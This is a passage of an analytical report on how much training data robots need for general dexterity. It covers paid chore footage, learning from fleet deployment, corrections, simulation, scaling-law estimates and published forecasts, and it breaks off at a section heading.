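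Permission to record is a tighter limit. A cook who agrees to wear a camera can't agree on behalf of the coworkers and customers it films, and the restaurant's owner may not want competitors to see the kitchen. Shao notes that paid recordings may capture coworkers and passersby. PulseAugur's *AI firms pay for real-world chore footage to train robots* reports that the startup Pronto faced a backlash in India for recording without explicit consent. Much of the work that robot makers hope to automate is in hospitals, care homes and factories, which would probably be especially hard to record.

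Some companies offer householders something in return for footage. Shift, another startup, cleans their homes for free. Others avoid filming in homes by using staged "data farms", where workers repeat tasks for the camera. This makes consent simple, but it loses most of the variety that makes recording in real homes worthwhile.

### Checking the recordings

Paying strangers by the video also invites cheating. Figure's software first rejects poor-quality recordings, then human analysts look for contributors who deliberately get around the filters. Next, the software discards segments that are too similar to those already accepted. Figure also uses quotas to balance the tasks, and adds written descriptions as the last step.

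Labeling can take as much labor as recording. *FineART* contains 533,913 labeled steps, or about 310 per hour of recordings. If a person spent ten seconds on each step, labeling an hour of recordings would take 52 minutes. Choghari and colleagues had a second team do the labeling and a third check quality. AI models can now write many of the labels, but Rick Zhuang of NVIDIA told Shao that human review is still essential when hands make subtle movements or objects are partly hidden.

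### The same chores again

Every 1,000 hours of Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. These counts can't all keep growing in proportion to the hours. If they did, 10 million hours would contain 3.7 million different tasks, and people probably don't do that many manual tasks that differ enough to matter for training a robot.

In large collections of text, the number of different words grows much more slowly than the total number of words. Recorded tasks probably behave similarly, because most people cook, clean and fold laundry, and few rebuild engines. If the number of tasks grew with the square root of the hours, recording 10,000 times as many hours would yield 100 times as many tasks, and 10 million hours would contain about 37,000 tasks.

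Repetition also raises the price of useful data. Suppose a company pays contributors $6 per uploaded hour of video and keeps half the footage, so each accepted hour costs $12. If it later rejects nine hours in ten because they resemble older recordings, each accepted hour costs $60, even though contributors earn the same. The company could avoid this by paying only for accepted videos, but then fewer people might record.

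Yao Maoqing says the market already has too much clothes-folding data, and that customers now want plumbing, car repair, hairdressing and manicures. People who can do these jobs well are scarcer and charge more than people who can fold clothes. In October 2026, the data company HUMXN began paying for plumbing, electrical work and other home services in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami so that it could record them (HUMXN, 2026). If a plumber charges $150 an hour, a billion dollars buys fewer than 7 million hours, about a tenth of the hours it buys at Nomura's lowest video price.

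## Can working robots generate their own training data?

A company that wants recordings of plumbing has to pay a plumber for every hour recorded. A robot already doing paid work could record itself at little extra cost, and the recordings would fit its body exactly. Many robot companies hope that these recordings will eventually replace most paid recording.

### How the loop works, and why it may not start

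Suppose a company supplies a warehouse with 20 robots that pack boxes. Each robot records its camera images and movements. When one gets stuck, an operator takes over remotely and finishes the job, producing a demonstration of how to recover. The company retrains the policy on these corrections and sends the new version to all 20 robots. They now fail less often, so one operator can look after more of them and the service gets cheaper. More warehouses sign up, where the robots encounter new boxes and shelves and make new mistakes.

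Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes training on data from working robots as a possible flywheel that would favor the companies with the best robots. The robotics company Nomagic says it already uses a VLA for selected difficult cases at a paying customer, and that it trains on unusual cases from live operation.

Customers want robots that are already useful, but making most robots useful takes data from robots at work. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that self-driving cars avoided this problem because people bought the cars and drove them manually, which generated data before the cars had any autonomy. Dream Labs hopes that cheap hardware and general models will let robots avoid it too. A two-armed setup now costs as little as $2,000, and the company's Dream-1 model can control some two-armed robots without any data from them. However,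 some of the runs the company shows are hand-picked, so a buyer can't use them to judge how often the robot would succeed.

Industrial humanoids are still expensive. eWeek's *World Robot Conference Puts China’s Humanoids to the Factory Test* cites typical prices of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $44,000 to $74,000). To pay for itself within two years, a robot would have to cost about 160,000 yuan including maintenance.

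Failures can also make the work unprofitable. If a completed task earns v, a failure costs c in operator time and lost output, and a share f of attempts fail, average earnings per attempt are

v(1 − f) − cf

With v at 5 cents and c at $2, a robot that fails 5% of the time loses about 5 cents per attempt, while one that fails 0.5% of the time earns about 4 cents. *Moneyball for Physical AI* cites similar thresholds, with deployment starting at 95% success and becoming profitable at 99.5%, so a robot's data still costs money until the robot reaches the higher figure.

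### How much data can a fleet produce?

The useful data that a fleet produces in a year is

H = R × T × s × k

R is the number of robots, T is the hours each one works, s is the share of that time the company records, and k is the share of the recordings worth keeping for training.

Even the number of robots is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *China robot makers flock to Beijing show seek path to mass adoption* gives 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives nearly 25,000, from the research firm IDC. The Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) puts China's shipments alone above 40,000.

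Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China, for example, leaves out robots made for prototypes, trials or internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

The firms also disagree about what the robots do. Counterpoint assigns more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, data production and research, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. According to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses, though "commercial" may be very broad.

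Counterpoint's breakdown fits better with other evidence. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025. The robotics analyst Georg Stieler told Reuters that 50% to 70% of the humanoids produced in 2026 could go to "data factories" instead of working for paying customers.

Counterpoint's figures imply that about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. American fleets are much smaller than Chinese ones. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

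Conventional factory arms are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. But most repeat a programmed path, so k is close to zero. Consumer robots can have the same problem. Dream Labs notes that Hugging Face sold more than 10,000 of its $399 Microducks in four days, but these robots walk and roller-skate rather than do housework.

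The table applies the formula to four fleets. The first two robot counts come from published figures, the third is half of the 50,000 shipments Counterpoint projects for 2026, and the last is hypothetical. All the other inputs are assumptions.

| Fleet | Robots | Hours each per year | Share recorded | Share worth keeping | Useful hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bots, an American maker of robot arms | 300 | 4,000 | 50% | 5% | 30,000 |
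| Humanoids shipped to factories and warehouses, first half of 2026 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 5% | 400,000 |
| Humanoids in data factories | 25,000 | 4,800 | 50% | 10% | 6 million |
| Home robots | 10,000 | 700 | 50% | 30% | 1 million |

The 4,000 humanoids in factories and warehouses would record 8 million hours a year before any was discarded. Figure's contributors upload that much video in about 100 days.

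The data factories are a form of paid recording, since each robot needs an operator. Running 25,000 robots for two shifts a day would take about 50,000 people. Nomura expects the industry to need only about 3 million hours of teleoperation a year even when it ships 100,000 humanoids annually. Many of the data-factory robots will therefore probably record much less than the table assumes, or there will be fewer of them than Stieler expects.

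IDC forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. If 18% of them went to factories and warehouses, the same assumptions would give about 9 million useful hours a year from that year's robots alone. But the result is proportional to k, the share of recordings worth keeping, and the 5% used for k is a guess. If k were only 0.5%, the total would be under a million hours.

### Do paying customers teach a robot anything new?

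Evan Beard, who runs Standard Bots, believes deployment is the best way to collect data. *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026) reports that the company has more than 300 robots with customers and annualized revenue of $24 million. The company is willing to start a job when its robots succeed 95% of the time. Its staff correct the remaining failures remotely, and the company trains on the corrections. McCormick and Beard say this brings failures close to zero within weeks, though they give no measurements.

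Beard also expects skills to carry over from one job to the next. A robot that has learned to wiggle a screwdriver until it drops into the slot can use that skill for the next customer. Each job would then make similar jobs easier, and customers' payments would fund the data collection.

Kyle Vedder, who works at Physical Intelligence, doubts that training on data from working robots leads to general ability. As *Moneyball for Physical AI* summarizes his objection, the sites willing to pay for an early robot are the ones where little changes. A robot learns almost nothing new from the ten-thousandth identical box on a conveyor. Vedder contrasts this with text from the web, which he calls a "Novelty Pump" because almost every new page contained something new.

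According to *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, customers typically need success rates of 97% to 99.9% or more, and the easiest way to reach them is to restrict the task, for example by fixing the lighting and the position of the parts. Those restrictions also remove most of the variation that could make the data useful for another job.

Useful failures then become rarer as the robot improves. The last column extends McCormick and Beard's example of a robot that performs a task 1,000 times a day.

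| Success rate | Failures per day | Days to collect 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |

A thousand robots doing the same job with a 99.9% success rate would still produce 1,000 failures a day. Self-driving companies can use data this way because driving is valuable enough to support an enormous fleet, but few manual jobs have a market that large.

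*Moneyball for Physical AI* compares a deployment to an oil well whose output declines. It models the total useful information after n attempts as

U(n) = U₀ + ΔU × (1 − e^(−n/n₀))

U₀ is what the developer had at the start, ΔU is everything the site can add, and n₀ sets how quickly that runs out. After n₀ attempts the company has gained 63% of ΔU, and after 3n₀ it has gained 95%. If n₀ were 20,000, a robot making 1,000 attempts a day would reach 95% in two months.

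In Lin and colleagues' experiments, repetition in familiar places soon stopped helping, which supports Vedder's view of what happens within one site. Beard's argument depends more on variety across sites, and 300 robots each doing a different job could supply a great deal of it, even if each job were repetitive.

The best test would be whether each new job takes less engineering work than the last, a measure that *Moneyball for Physical AI* recommends companies track. McCormick and Beard write that similar jobs seem to be getting easier, but they publish no costs per job. Their approach is a plausible way to make a robot reliable at one task, but there is much less evidence that it leads to general dexterity.

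Homes would be better for learning because something is always different. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* gives the examples of Weave Robotics and 1X, whose operators can take over a home robot when it cannot do a task. However, the operators' time is expensive, and a mistake in a home can hurt someone.

### Learning from corrections

Corrections help because they cover situations that the policy actually reaches. In DAgger, the standard method, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the developer runs the current policy and has an expert show the right action in the situations that result. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

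*Real2Worlds2Real* measured the effect in a simulated task of placing a cup on a plate, with 100 test attempts in familiar scenes and 100 in new ones.

| Training data | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demonstrations | 66% | 52% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 76% | 49% |
| 2,000 demonstrations plus corrections | 87% | 73% |

Doubling the demonstrations made no clear difference in new scenes, but the corrections cut failures there almost in half. A control program provided the corrections automatically. On a real robot, a person would usually have to provide them, which limits how many robots one company can supervise.

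### Learning from success and failure

Reinforcement learning can train a robot on its own attempts as well as on human corrections. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6*, from November 2025, describes a way to do this with a VLA. The robot tries a task many times, people sometimes step in to correct it, and someone marks whether each attempt succeeded. A second network learns from these recordings to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish.

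The predictions help separate good movements from bad ones, even within a single attempt. Suppose the network predicts that making an espresso will take another 40 seconds. The robot moves for two seconds, and the prediction falls to 30, so the movement saved eight seconds. If the prediction had risen to 45, the movement would have added seven. The developers label each movement as better or worse than expected and train the policy on all of them. When the robot works, they instruct the policy to produce the better kind. The policy can also learn from failed attempts which movements to avoid.

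On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Based on the scaling exponent from Xiaomi's test, halving failures through pretraining alone would take about ten times the data.

Practice improved the robot's performance on the tasks it practiced, while pretraining aims to improve performance on all tasks. Practice also required people to reset the scene, judge the outcome and make corrections.

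Improvement on a real job can be slow. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* reports that Xiaomi's robots took about four months to go from 90.2% to 98% success at inserting a nut. Failures fell about fivefold, but the robots still failed once in 50 attempts.

### Practicing in a copy of the real world

Vedder considers it impractical for people to correct a robot through every new task. He expects robot models to develop the way language models did, which first learned to imitate text and then became more reliable at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. He proposes building simulations of real scenes, letting the robot's policy practice in them, and then returning the policy to the real robot.

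Simulation removes several limits in the fleet formula. A thousand simulated robots running around the clock at ordinary speed would produce 8.8 million hours of practice a year. They break nothing, and a program can reset the scene instantly. The share of that practice worth keeping depends on how varied the scenes are and how closely they match reality.

*Real2Worlds2Real* automates the process with an agent powered by GPT-6 Astra. The agent writes programs that build three-dimensional copies of the objects shown in images or video. It then runs the simulation, checks whether the objects move and collide plausibly, and corrects any errors. It can also vary the objects, layout and lighting to create more scenes for practice.

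The researchers compared this kind of practice with practice on a physical robot. For each task, they trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to train an add-on that adjusted the policy's movements. Both kinds of practice used the same amount of data. The table gives success rates on the real robot, with 30 attempts per task.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice on the real robot | Practice in simulation |
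|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Stacking a cup | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Inserting a gear | 43% | 87% | 93% |
| Taking out a tissue and wiping a table | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Tightening a bottle cap | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Average | 53% | 85% | 91% |

The averages for simulated and real practice are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Matching real practice is still impressive, because simulated practice is much easier to expand. The paper suggests that simulation helped by exposing the policy to a wider range of object positions.

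The simulated copy has to be accurate where the objects touch. Another simulation system, SimFoundry, rebuilt the gears without teeth and put the shafts the wrong distance apart. After practicing with those gears, the robot succeeded in 40% of attempts, no better than before.

### Cloth, cables and worn parts

McCormick and Beard argue that simulation works well for walking but poorly for much factory work. Walking mostly involves rigid parts, and a program can easily score a robot's speed and balance. Manual work often involves soft packaging, fluids, cables or surfaces whose friction changes with wear, and it can be hard to score. For example, a program that rewards a robot for putting a part in place may fail to detect that the robot scratched it.

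*Real2Worlds2Real* weakens part of this objection, since inserting gears and tightening caps both depend on contact. Its agent can also estimate physical properties from video, with an average error of 4.2% across seven tests, compared with 25% for typical values that a language model supplied. But those tests covered friction, bounciness and the length of a pendulum, not the stiffness of cloth or the wear on a machine.

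The evidence for soft objects is weaker. The tissue task had the lowest success rate after simulated practice, although practice on the real robot helped even less. In a separate cloth-folding test, a policy succeeded with 83% of familiar garments and 55% of new ones, but both figures come from simulation, so they don't show whether the policy could fold real clothes.

McCormick and Beard also object that building accurate simulations takes too much manual work. AI agents are weakening this objection. When the agent in *Real2Worlds2Real* could reuse procedures from related tasks, it used about half as many tokens to build a scene for cutting a lemon (13.9 million instead of 28.1 million).

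Beard and Vedder disagree less about simulation than about deployment. McCormick and Beard think simulation is most useful after robots start work, when developers can reproduce a real failure and have the robot practice many variations of it. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts may supply only one new problem a day, but a developer could turn that problem into thousands of simulated attempts overnight. For rigid parts, this could make a small fleet much more useful than one would expect from its recorded hours.

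## How much data would general dexterity need, and when could it exist?

Nobody knows how much data a robot would need to do most human hand work. We can estimate the amount by comparing robots with language models or with children, or by extending a measured scaling curve. The estimates range from less data than companies already have to more hours than humanity has ever lived. Any date based on them is therefore very uncertain, but the calculation shows which unknowns matter most.

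### A hundred thousand years of reading

The best-known estimate comes from UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Goldberg writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images in a large model's training data. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings. At that pace, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT has would take 100,000 years.

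Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence as the source of the conversion. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes a similar conversion by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and we can reconstruct its arithmetic. A language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 500 million hours. That is about 170,000 years at eight hours a day, which matches LeCun's figure, or 57,000 years without a break.

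Collection has become much faster since Goldberg wrote. At the rate Figure's app was receiving video in September 2026, collecting 100,000 years of it would take 30 years. But Goldberg wants video combined with robot motion commands, and he considers it extremely difficult to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. *EgoScale* and similar studies have since found that even rough estimates of hand movement are useful for pretraining. They still needed some robot data, and the largest robot collection described earlier, at 20,000 hours, is just over two years long.

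Hours are also a poor measure of what robots can learn from a dataset. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, but that data covers a very narrow range of work.

### How many words is an hour of movement worth?

The main objection to Goldberg's comparison is that it equates hours of video and movement with hours of reading, when reading time is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from text. LeCun also compares vision and text in bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which about 10^15 bytes have reached the visual cortex. The language model's text is only 2 × 10^13 bytes, or about 320 hours of a child's vision.

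Counting bytes has the opposite problem, because each video frame is nearly identical to the one before. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made this point in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He preferred to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on both images and text. By that comparison, the company's data was 10 to 100 times too small.

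*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, assumes that a robot records ten frames a second, each containing one useful token. Matching the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2 would then take one robot about 56 million hours, or 6,300 years. The newsletter raises this to 70,000 years to allow for wasted time, then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten for human video to get 0.7 years. The last two factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes, as the newsletter acknowledges, that simulation and human video teach a robot different things.

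The table shows how much the conversion matters. All the results are illustrative.

| Text to match | Conversion | Hours of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | Reading time | 500 million |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | One useful token per frame | 56 million |
| 300 billion tokens (GPT-3) | Reading time | 15 million |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 100 useful tokens per frame | 560,000 |
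| 10 trillion tokens | Bytes of vision | 320 |

The figures in the last two rows look too low, because Generalist had more than half a million hours of data in April 2026 and had not achieved general dexterity.

Even a perfect conversion would assume, on weak grounds, that robots need as much data as language models. Developers trained language models on trillions of tokens because the text existed and adding more kept helping, not because anyone had calculated that language required that much. Levine told Patel that robotics probably needs as much experience as language, but that researchers don't know.

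### A childhood of practice

People learn to use their hands with much less data. Someone awake 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by age 18. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data is about one childhood's worth, and Generalist had nearly five childhoods' worth by April 2026. If childhood were the right comparison, developers would already have enough data.

The comparison leaves out what evolution supplied. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in *On logic and generative AI*, wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. That experience can't simply be counted as training data, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little for detailed recordings of our ancestors' movements. Evolution more likely provided a capable body, useful reflexes and an efficient way to learn. Children can also choose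 what to try and feel what happens, while a model in pretraining mostly learns from recordings of people.

Language gives a rough idea of how much more data models need than people do. Children encounter about 10 million to 100 million words by adolescence, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), while competitive language models train on trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens contain 75,000 to 750,000 times as many words as a child encounters. If robots needed the same multiple of a person's waking hours, they would need about 8 billion to 80 billion hours of data.

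That is probably much too high, because a language model learns many languages and professions, while general dexterity means matching one ordinary adult. *Reading Without a Reader* treats such comparisons as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The comparison with childhood therefore gives a low estimate if we ignore evolution and a very high one if we assume robots learn as inefficiently as language models.

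In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026), NVIDIA researcher Joel Jang predicts that within a few years someone will train a model on 100 million hours of first-person video, a scale between these extremes. This is about 150 human lifetimes, or the waking hours of nearly a thousand childhoods. Video doesn't record force or touch, but Jang hypothesizes that a model trained on enough of it will need only a little touch data. Nobody has yet demonstrated this at that scale.

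### Running a scaling law backward

A measured scaling law avoids these analogies. Researchers usually use one to predict performance from the amount of data, but they can also solve it for the data. If the failure rate follows a power law with exponent a, reducing it from f₀ to f₁ takes

M = (f₀/f₁)^(1/a)

times as much data. In Xiaomi's test, the failure rate was 25% after 20,000 hours and the exponent was about 0.3. Reaching 5% would take about 4 million hours, and reaching 1% would take about 900 million.

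These figures assume that the power law continues far beyond the data. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of how much that assumption matters. It pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, gave each the same robot training, and tested them in a simulator. Success in unfamiliar scenes rose from 49.1% to 73.2%, gaining about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in hours of video.

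The table extends that line and also a power law for failures. Both curves pass through the results at 100 and 50,000 hours.

| Target success in unfamiliar scenes | Hours needed, straight line | Hours needed, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 million | 700 million |
| 99% | 40 million | 3 × 10^18 |

The straight line is too optimistic near 100%, because it reaches 100% at about 50 million hours and then keeps rising. The power law has an exponent of only 0.10, and its last figure is more hours than all humans have ever lived. If that curve is right, more data of the same kind will never, in practice, bring the robot to 99%.

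The answer also depends on how hard the test is. On a harder test, in which the simulator added random changes, success rose from 21.5% to 42.9%. Even if success kept rising along the optimistic straight line, reaching 90% would take about 44 billion hours of data.

The same paper's real-robot results also suggest a shallow slope. Adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate from 20% to 30.5% on 20 tasks without task-specific training. If we count human and robot hours equally, the exponent is again about 0.1.

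The exponent may also change as models grow. *RoboJEPA* (2026) compared formulas for how a model's error in predicting what happens next falls as computing power increases. A "second-order" power law, whose exponent varies, predicted the held-out results two to three times more accurately than the standard one. The test related prediction error to computing power, so it doesn't establish which curve relates success to data. But it shows that a standard power law can fit existing results and still extrapolate badly.

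*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that most real-robot success rates come from tens or hundreds of trials, which leaves the exponents uncertain. A law for prediction error, such as Generalist's, doesn't avoid the problem, because inverting it doesn't show how much data a robot needs to finish a job.

Developers also have to decide what kind of data to collect. Patel asked Levine why Physical Intelligence didn't immediately hire 100 times as many operators. Levine replied that collecting more of the same data could take a robot from ten tasks to a hundred, but that robustness, speed and handling of unusual cases might need other kinds of data. The company was still working out which kinds.

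### From a requirement to a date

Suppose general dexterity needs M times today's stock of data, and the stock doubles every d months. The wait is

d × log₂(M)

The values of M and d below are illustrative. Datasets for language models have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Potter cites.

| Data needed, as a multiple of today's stock | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
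|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 years | 20 years |

With exponential growth, even a large error in M has a limited effect on the date. If the true requirement is 10,000 times today's stock instead of 100 times, the wait only doubles.

But the growth has to continue. Starting from 500,000 hours, a 10,000-fold increase means 5 billion hours, and people would have to record half of them in the last six months. That would take about 2.5 million people working full time. All 5 billion hours would cost $30 billion at the estimated $6 an hour that Figure's contributors earn, or $70 billion at Nomura's lowest price for video.

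The estimate is very different if data is collected at a constant rate. Generalist collects 10,000 hours a week, or 520,000 hours a year. Starting from 500,000 hours, the company would take about 95 years to reach 50 million hours (M = 100). At Figure's September rate, it would take less than two years, provided all the video was usable.

The date also depends on what we count as today's stock of data. The largest robot collection has 20,000 hours, while OpenAI reportedly bought 10 million hours of mostly unspecified data. That is 500 times as much, or nine doublings, which would take four and a half years if the stock doubles every six months. A forecast that measures the requirement in robot hours and the stock in human hours could therefore be off by years, even if its assumptions about the future are right.

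Computing power is less likely to be the limit at first. Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models were typically trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. Developers could therefore use much more computing power with existing technology, if they were willing to pay for it.

### Better algorithms

The requirement can also shrink. If better methods halve the data needed every h months, the wait becomes

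log₂(M) / (1/d + 1/h)

With M at 10,000 and both d and h at 12 months, the wait falls from about 13 years to 6.6. The effect is even larger when the rate of data collection is constant. If the requirement in the 95-year example halved every year, Generalist would reach it in a little over four years, with fewer than 3 million hours of data.

No one has measured h for robots, though there is good evidence that better methods help. In a 2026 study of world-action models, Zhao and colleagues greatly improved a model's results in simulated tests by changing its design without adding data. But one set of experiments doesn't establish a yearly rate, and the next improvement may be harder to find.

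Forecasts can also easily count the same progress twice. Zheng and colleagues' robot learned to fold a shirt from only one robot demonstration and some matching human ones, but its model had already trained on more than 20,000 hours of human video. A forecast that includes the growth of pretraining data shouldn't also count the resulting drop in demonstrations needed as an algorithmic gain.

### Which input moves the date most?

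We can combine these formulas to compare the inputs. Substituting the scaling law for M gives

wait = log₂(f₀/f₁) / (a × (1/d + 1/h))

Suppose robots now fail at 20% of ordinary hand tasks in unfamiliar places, and general dexterity requires a failure rate of 2%. Suppose also that the exponent is 0.3, the stock of data doubles every 12 months, and the amount required halves every 24 months. M is then about 2,150, and the wait is 7.4 years. The table varies one input at a time, and all its numbers are illustrative.

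| Input | Starting value | Favorable value | Wait | Unfavorable value | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.4 years | 0.1 | 22 years |
| Target failure rate | 2% | 5% | 4.4 years | 0.2% | 15 years |
| Doubling time of data | 12 months | 6 months | 4.4 years | 24 months | 11 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 24 months | 12 months | 5.5 years | No improvement | 11 years |

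The date depends most on the exponent. The table's range is reasonable, since the large pretraining studies found exponents for task performance between about 0.08 and 0.3, and Lin and colleagues found steeper ones when they added new places and objects. The target failure rate has the second-largest effect. Each tenfold reduction in failures adds 7.4 years, so a robot good enough to help a person could arrive many years before one that can work alone.

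The ranking assumes that data keeps growing exponentially. If the rate of collection became constant, that lack of growth would matter more than anything else in the table, as the 95-year example shows.

Variety can also change the effective exponent. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma et al.) found that performance improved faster when the added hours included new tasks and scenes than when they did not. Suppose performance depends only on the number of different tasks, which grows with the square root of the hours. An exponent of 0.3 for tasks then becomes 0.15 for hours, and the wait grows from 7.4 years to 15.

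### Why the date could be much earlier or later

The formula assumes smooth progress, but robots can gain abilities suddenly, as Dyna Robotics' robot did with the lockbox key. General-purpose models could cause a larger jump. In XDOF's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often as the version before it, and XDOF didn't have to record any data. If such models keep improving at handling objects, the need for robot data could fall much faster than any steady halving time suggests.

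Robots may also combine skills in ways that nobody recorded. Levine said models can do this once their training is varied enough. He was answering Patel, who had argued that because people collect robot data deliberately, it won't contain unexpected abilities, and each new task might need thousands more examples. When one of Physical Intelligence's robots accidentally took two shirts from a bin, it put the extra one back, and when a shopping bag tipped over, the robot stood it up. The company had not set out to collect data for either response. These are small examples, and someone may have recorded something similar by chance. If this ability grows with scale, developers will need to record far fewer tasks than robots will eventually perform.

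Levine thinks it is more useful to ask how much data a robot needs before it can start doing paid work and learning from it. That could be much less than general dexterity requires. An early start would bring general dexterity sooner only if the robot kept learning new things from the work, which may not happen in repetitive jobs.

The calculation can also be far too optimistic, because more data may not remove the remaining failures. In *The Curse of Precision*, M is infinite at the simulated peg's limiting clearance, so collecting data faster doesn't bring the date closer. For work that precise, the date depends on when developers improve the equipment and the demonstrations. Their existing recordings may not contain what the robot needs to learn.

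## What dates do forecasters give, and what do they disagree about?

Published forecasts of when capable robots will arrive range from the end of 2026 to the 2040s. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different things. A robot that tidies a living room, one that can take over a factory job and one with hands as good as a person's could arrive many years apart.

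Most of the people who give dates have money at stake. Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, Wang Xingxing founded the robot maker Unitree, and Neura Robotics sells robots too. The skeptics also have companies. Rodney Brooks's Robust AI sells simpler warehouse robots, and Ken Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics.

### From tidy rooms to human hands

Levine describes a household robot whose owner would tell it once to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and check in on Mondays about the shopping, and which would then work for six months or a year. In September 2025, Patel pressed him for a median date for such a robot, and Levine settled on five years, or 2030. Patel inferred that it could do most blue-collar work, but Levine didn't go that far. He expects robots to start with a narrow range of jobs alongside people and take on more as they improve, and he declined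 to estimate what share of physical labor they would do in five years.

Forecasting platforms gave slightly later dates. Users of Metaculus (2024), a website that combines their forecasts, predict when someone will develop a reliable, general household robot. In October 2025 their median answer was August 2032, with the middle half of the distribution running from April 2029 to June 2038. That implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030. Manifold, a play-money market, has a similar question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030. Traders put the chance at 49% in December 2025, down from 67% in January.

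Metaculus forecasters have become more confident that a cheap, general-purpose robot will be on sale before 2030. The probability on *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. To count, a robot must learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000. It could meet those criteria without being reliable enough to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

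Forecasters give very different dates for different tasks. The median Metaculus forecast for a robot matching a kindergartner at building with LEGO was March 2027, while the median for a robot changing a diaper was July 2041. These medians can also be out of date. The middle range of the LEGO forecast began in April 2025, which had already passed by October 2025.

Neura's chief executive made the boldest claim, that he expects robots to take over every physical task within two to five years. "There will be no exceptions," he said in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* (August 2026). Taken literally, that includes surgery and changing diapers by 2031, which goes well beyond general dexterity. Jia Peng, co-founder of the Chinese robotics company 至简动力, gave a similar date for a much weaker milestone, saying in September 2026 that robots run by general models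 would take another three to five years to become truly productive, according to 数智前线.

At the other extreme, Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Brooks adds that it may still improve markedly before then. Levine and Brooks could both be right if a robot with simple grippers learned to run a house while its hands remained far worse than a person's. Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap assumes that data collection stays at its 2025 pace, so it isn't a dated forecast.

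| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Unitree | October 2026 | A robot tidies a room on command | End of 2026 or 2027 |
| Neura's chief executive | August 2026 | Robots take over every physical task | 2028 to 2031 |
| Jia, 至简动力 | September 2026 | Robots run by general models do productive work | 2029 to 2031 |
| Levine | September 2025 | A robot runs a house by itself | 2030 (median) |
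| Metaculus | October 2025 | Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (median) |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | A robot changes a diaper | July 2041 (median) |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Robot hands in use remain far worse than human ones | Beyond 2036 |

### How earlier forecasts have fared

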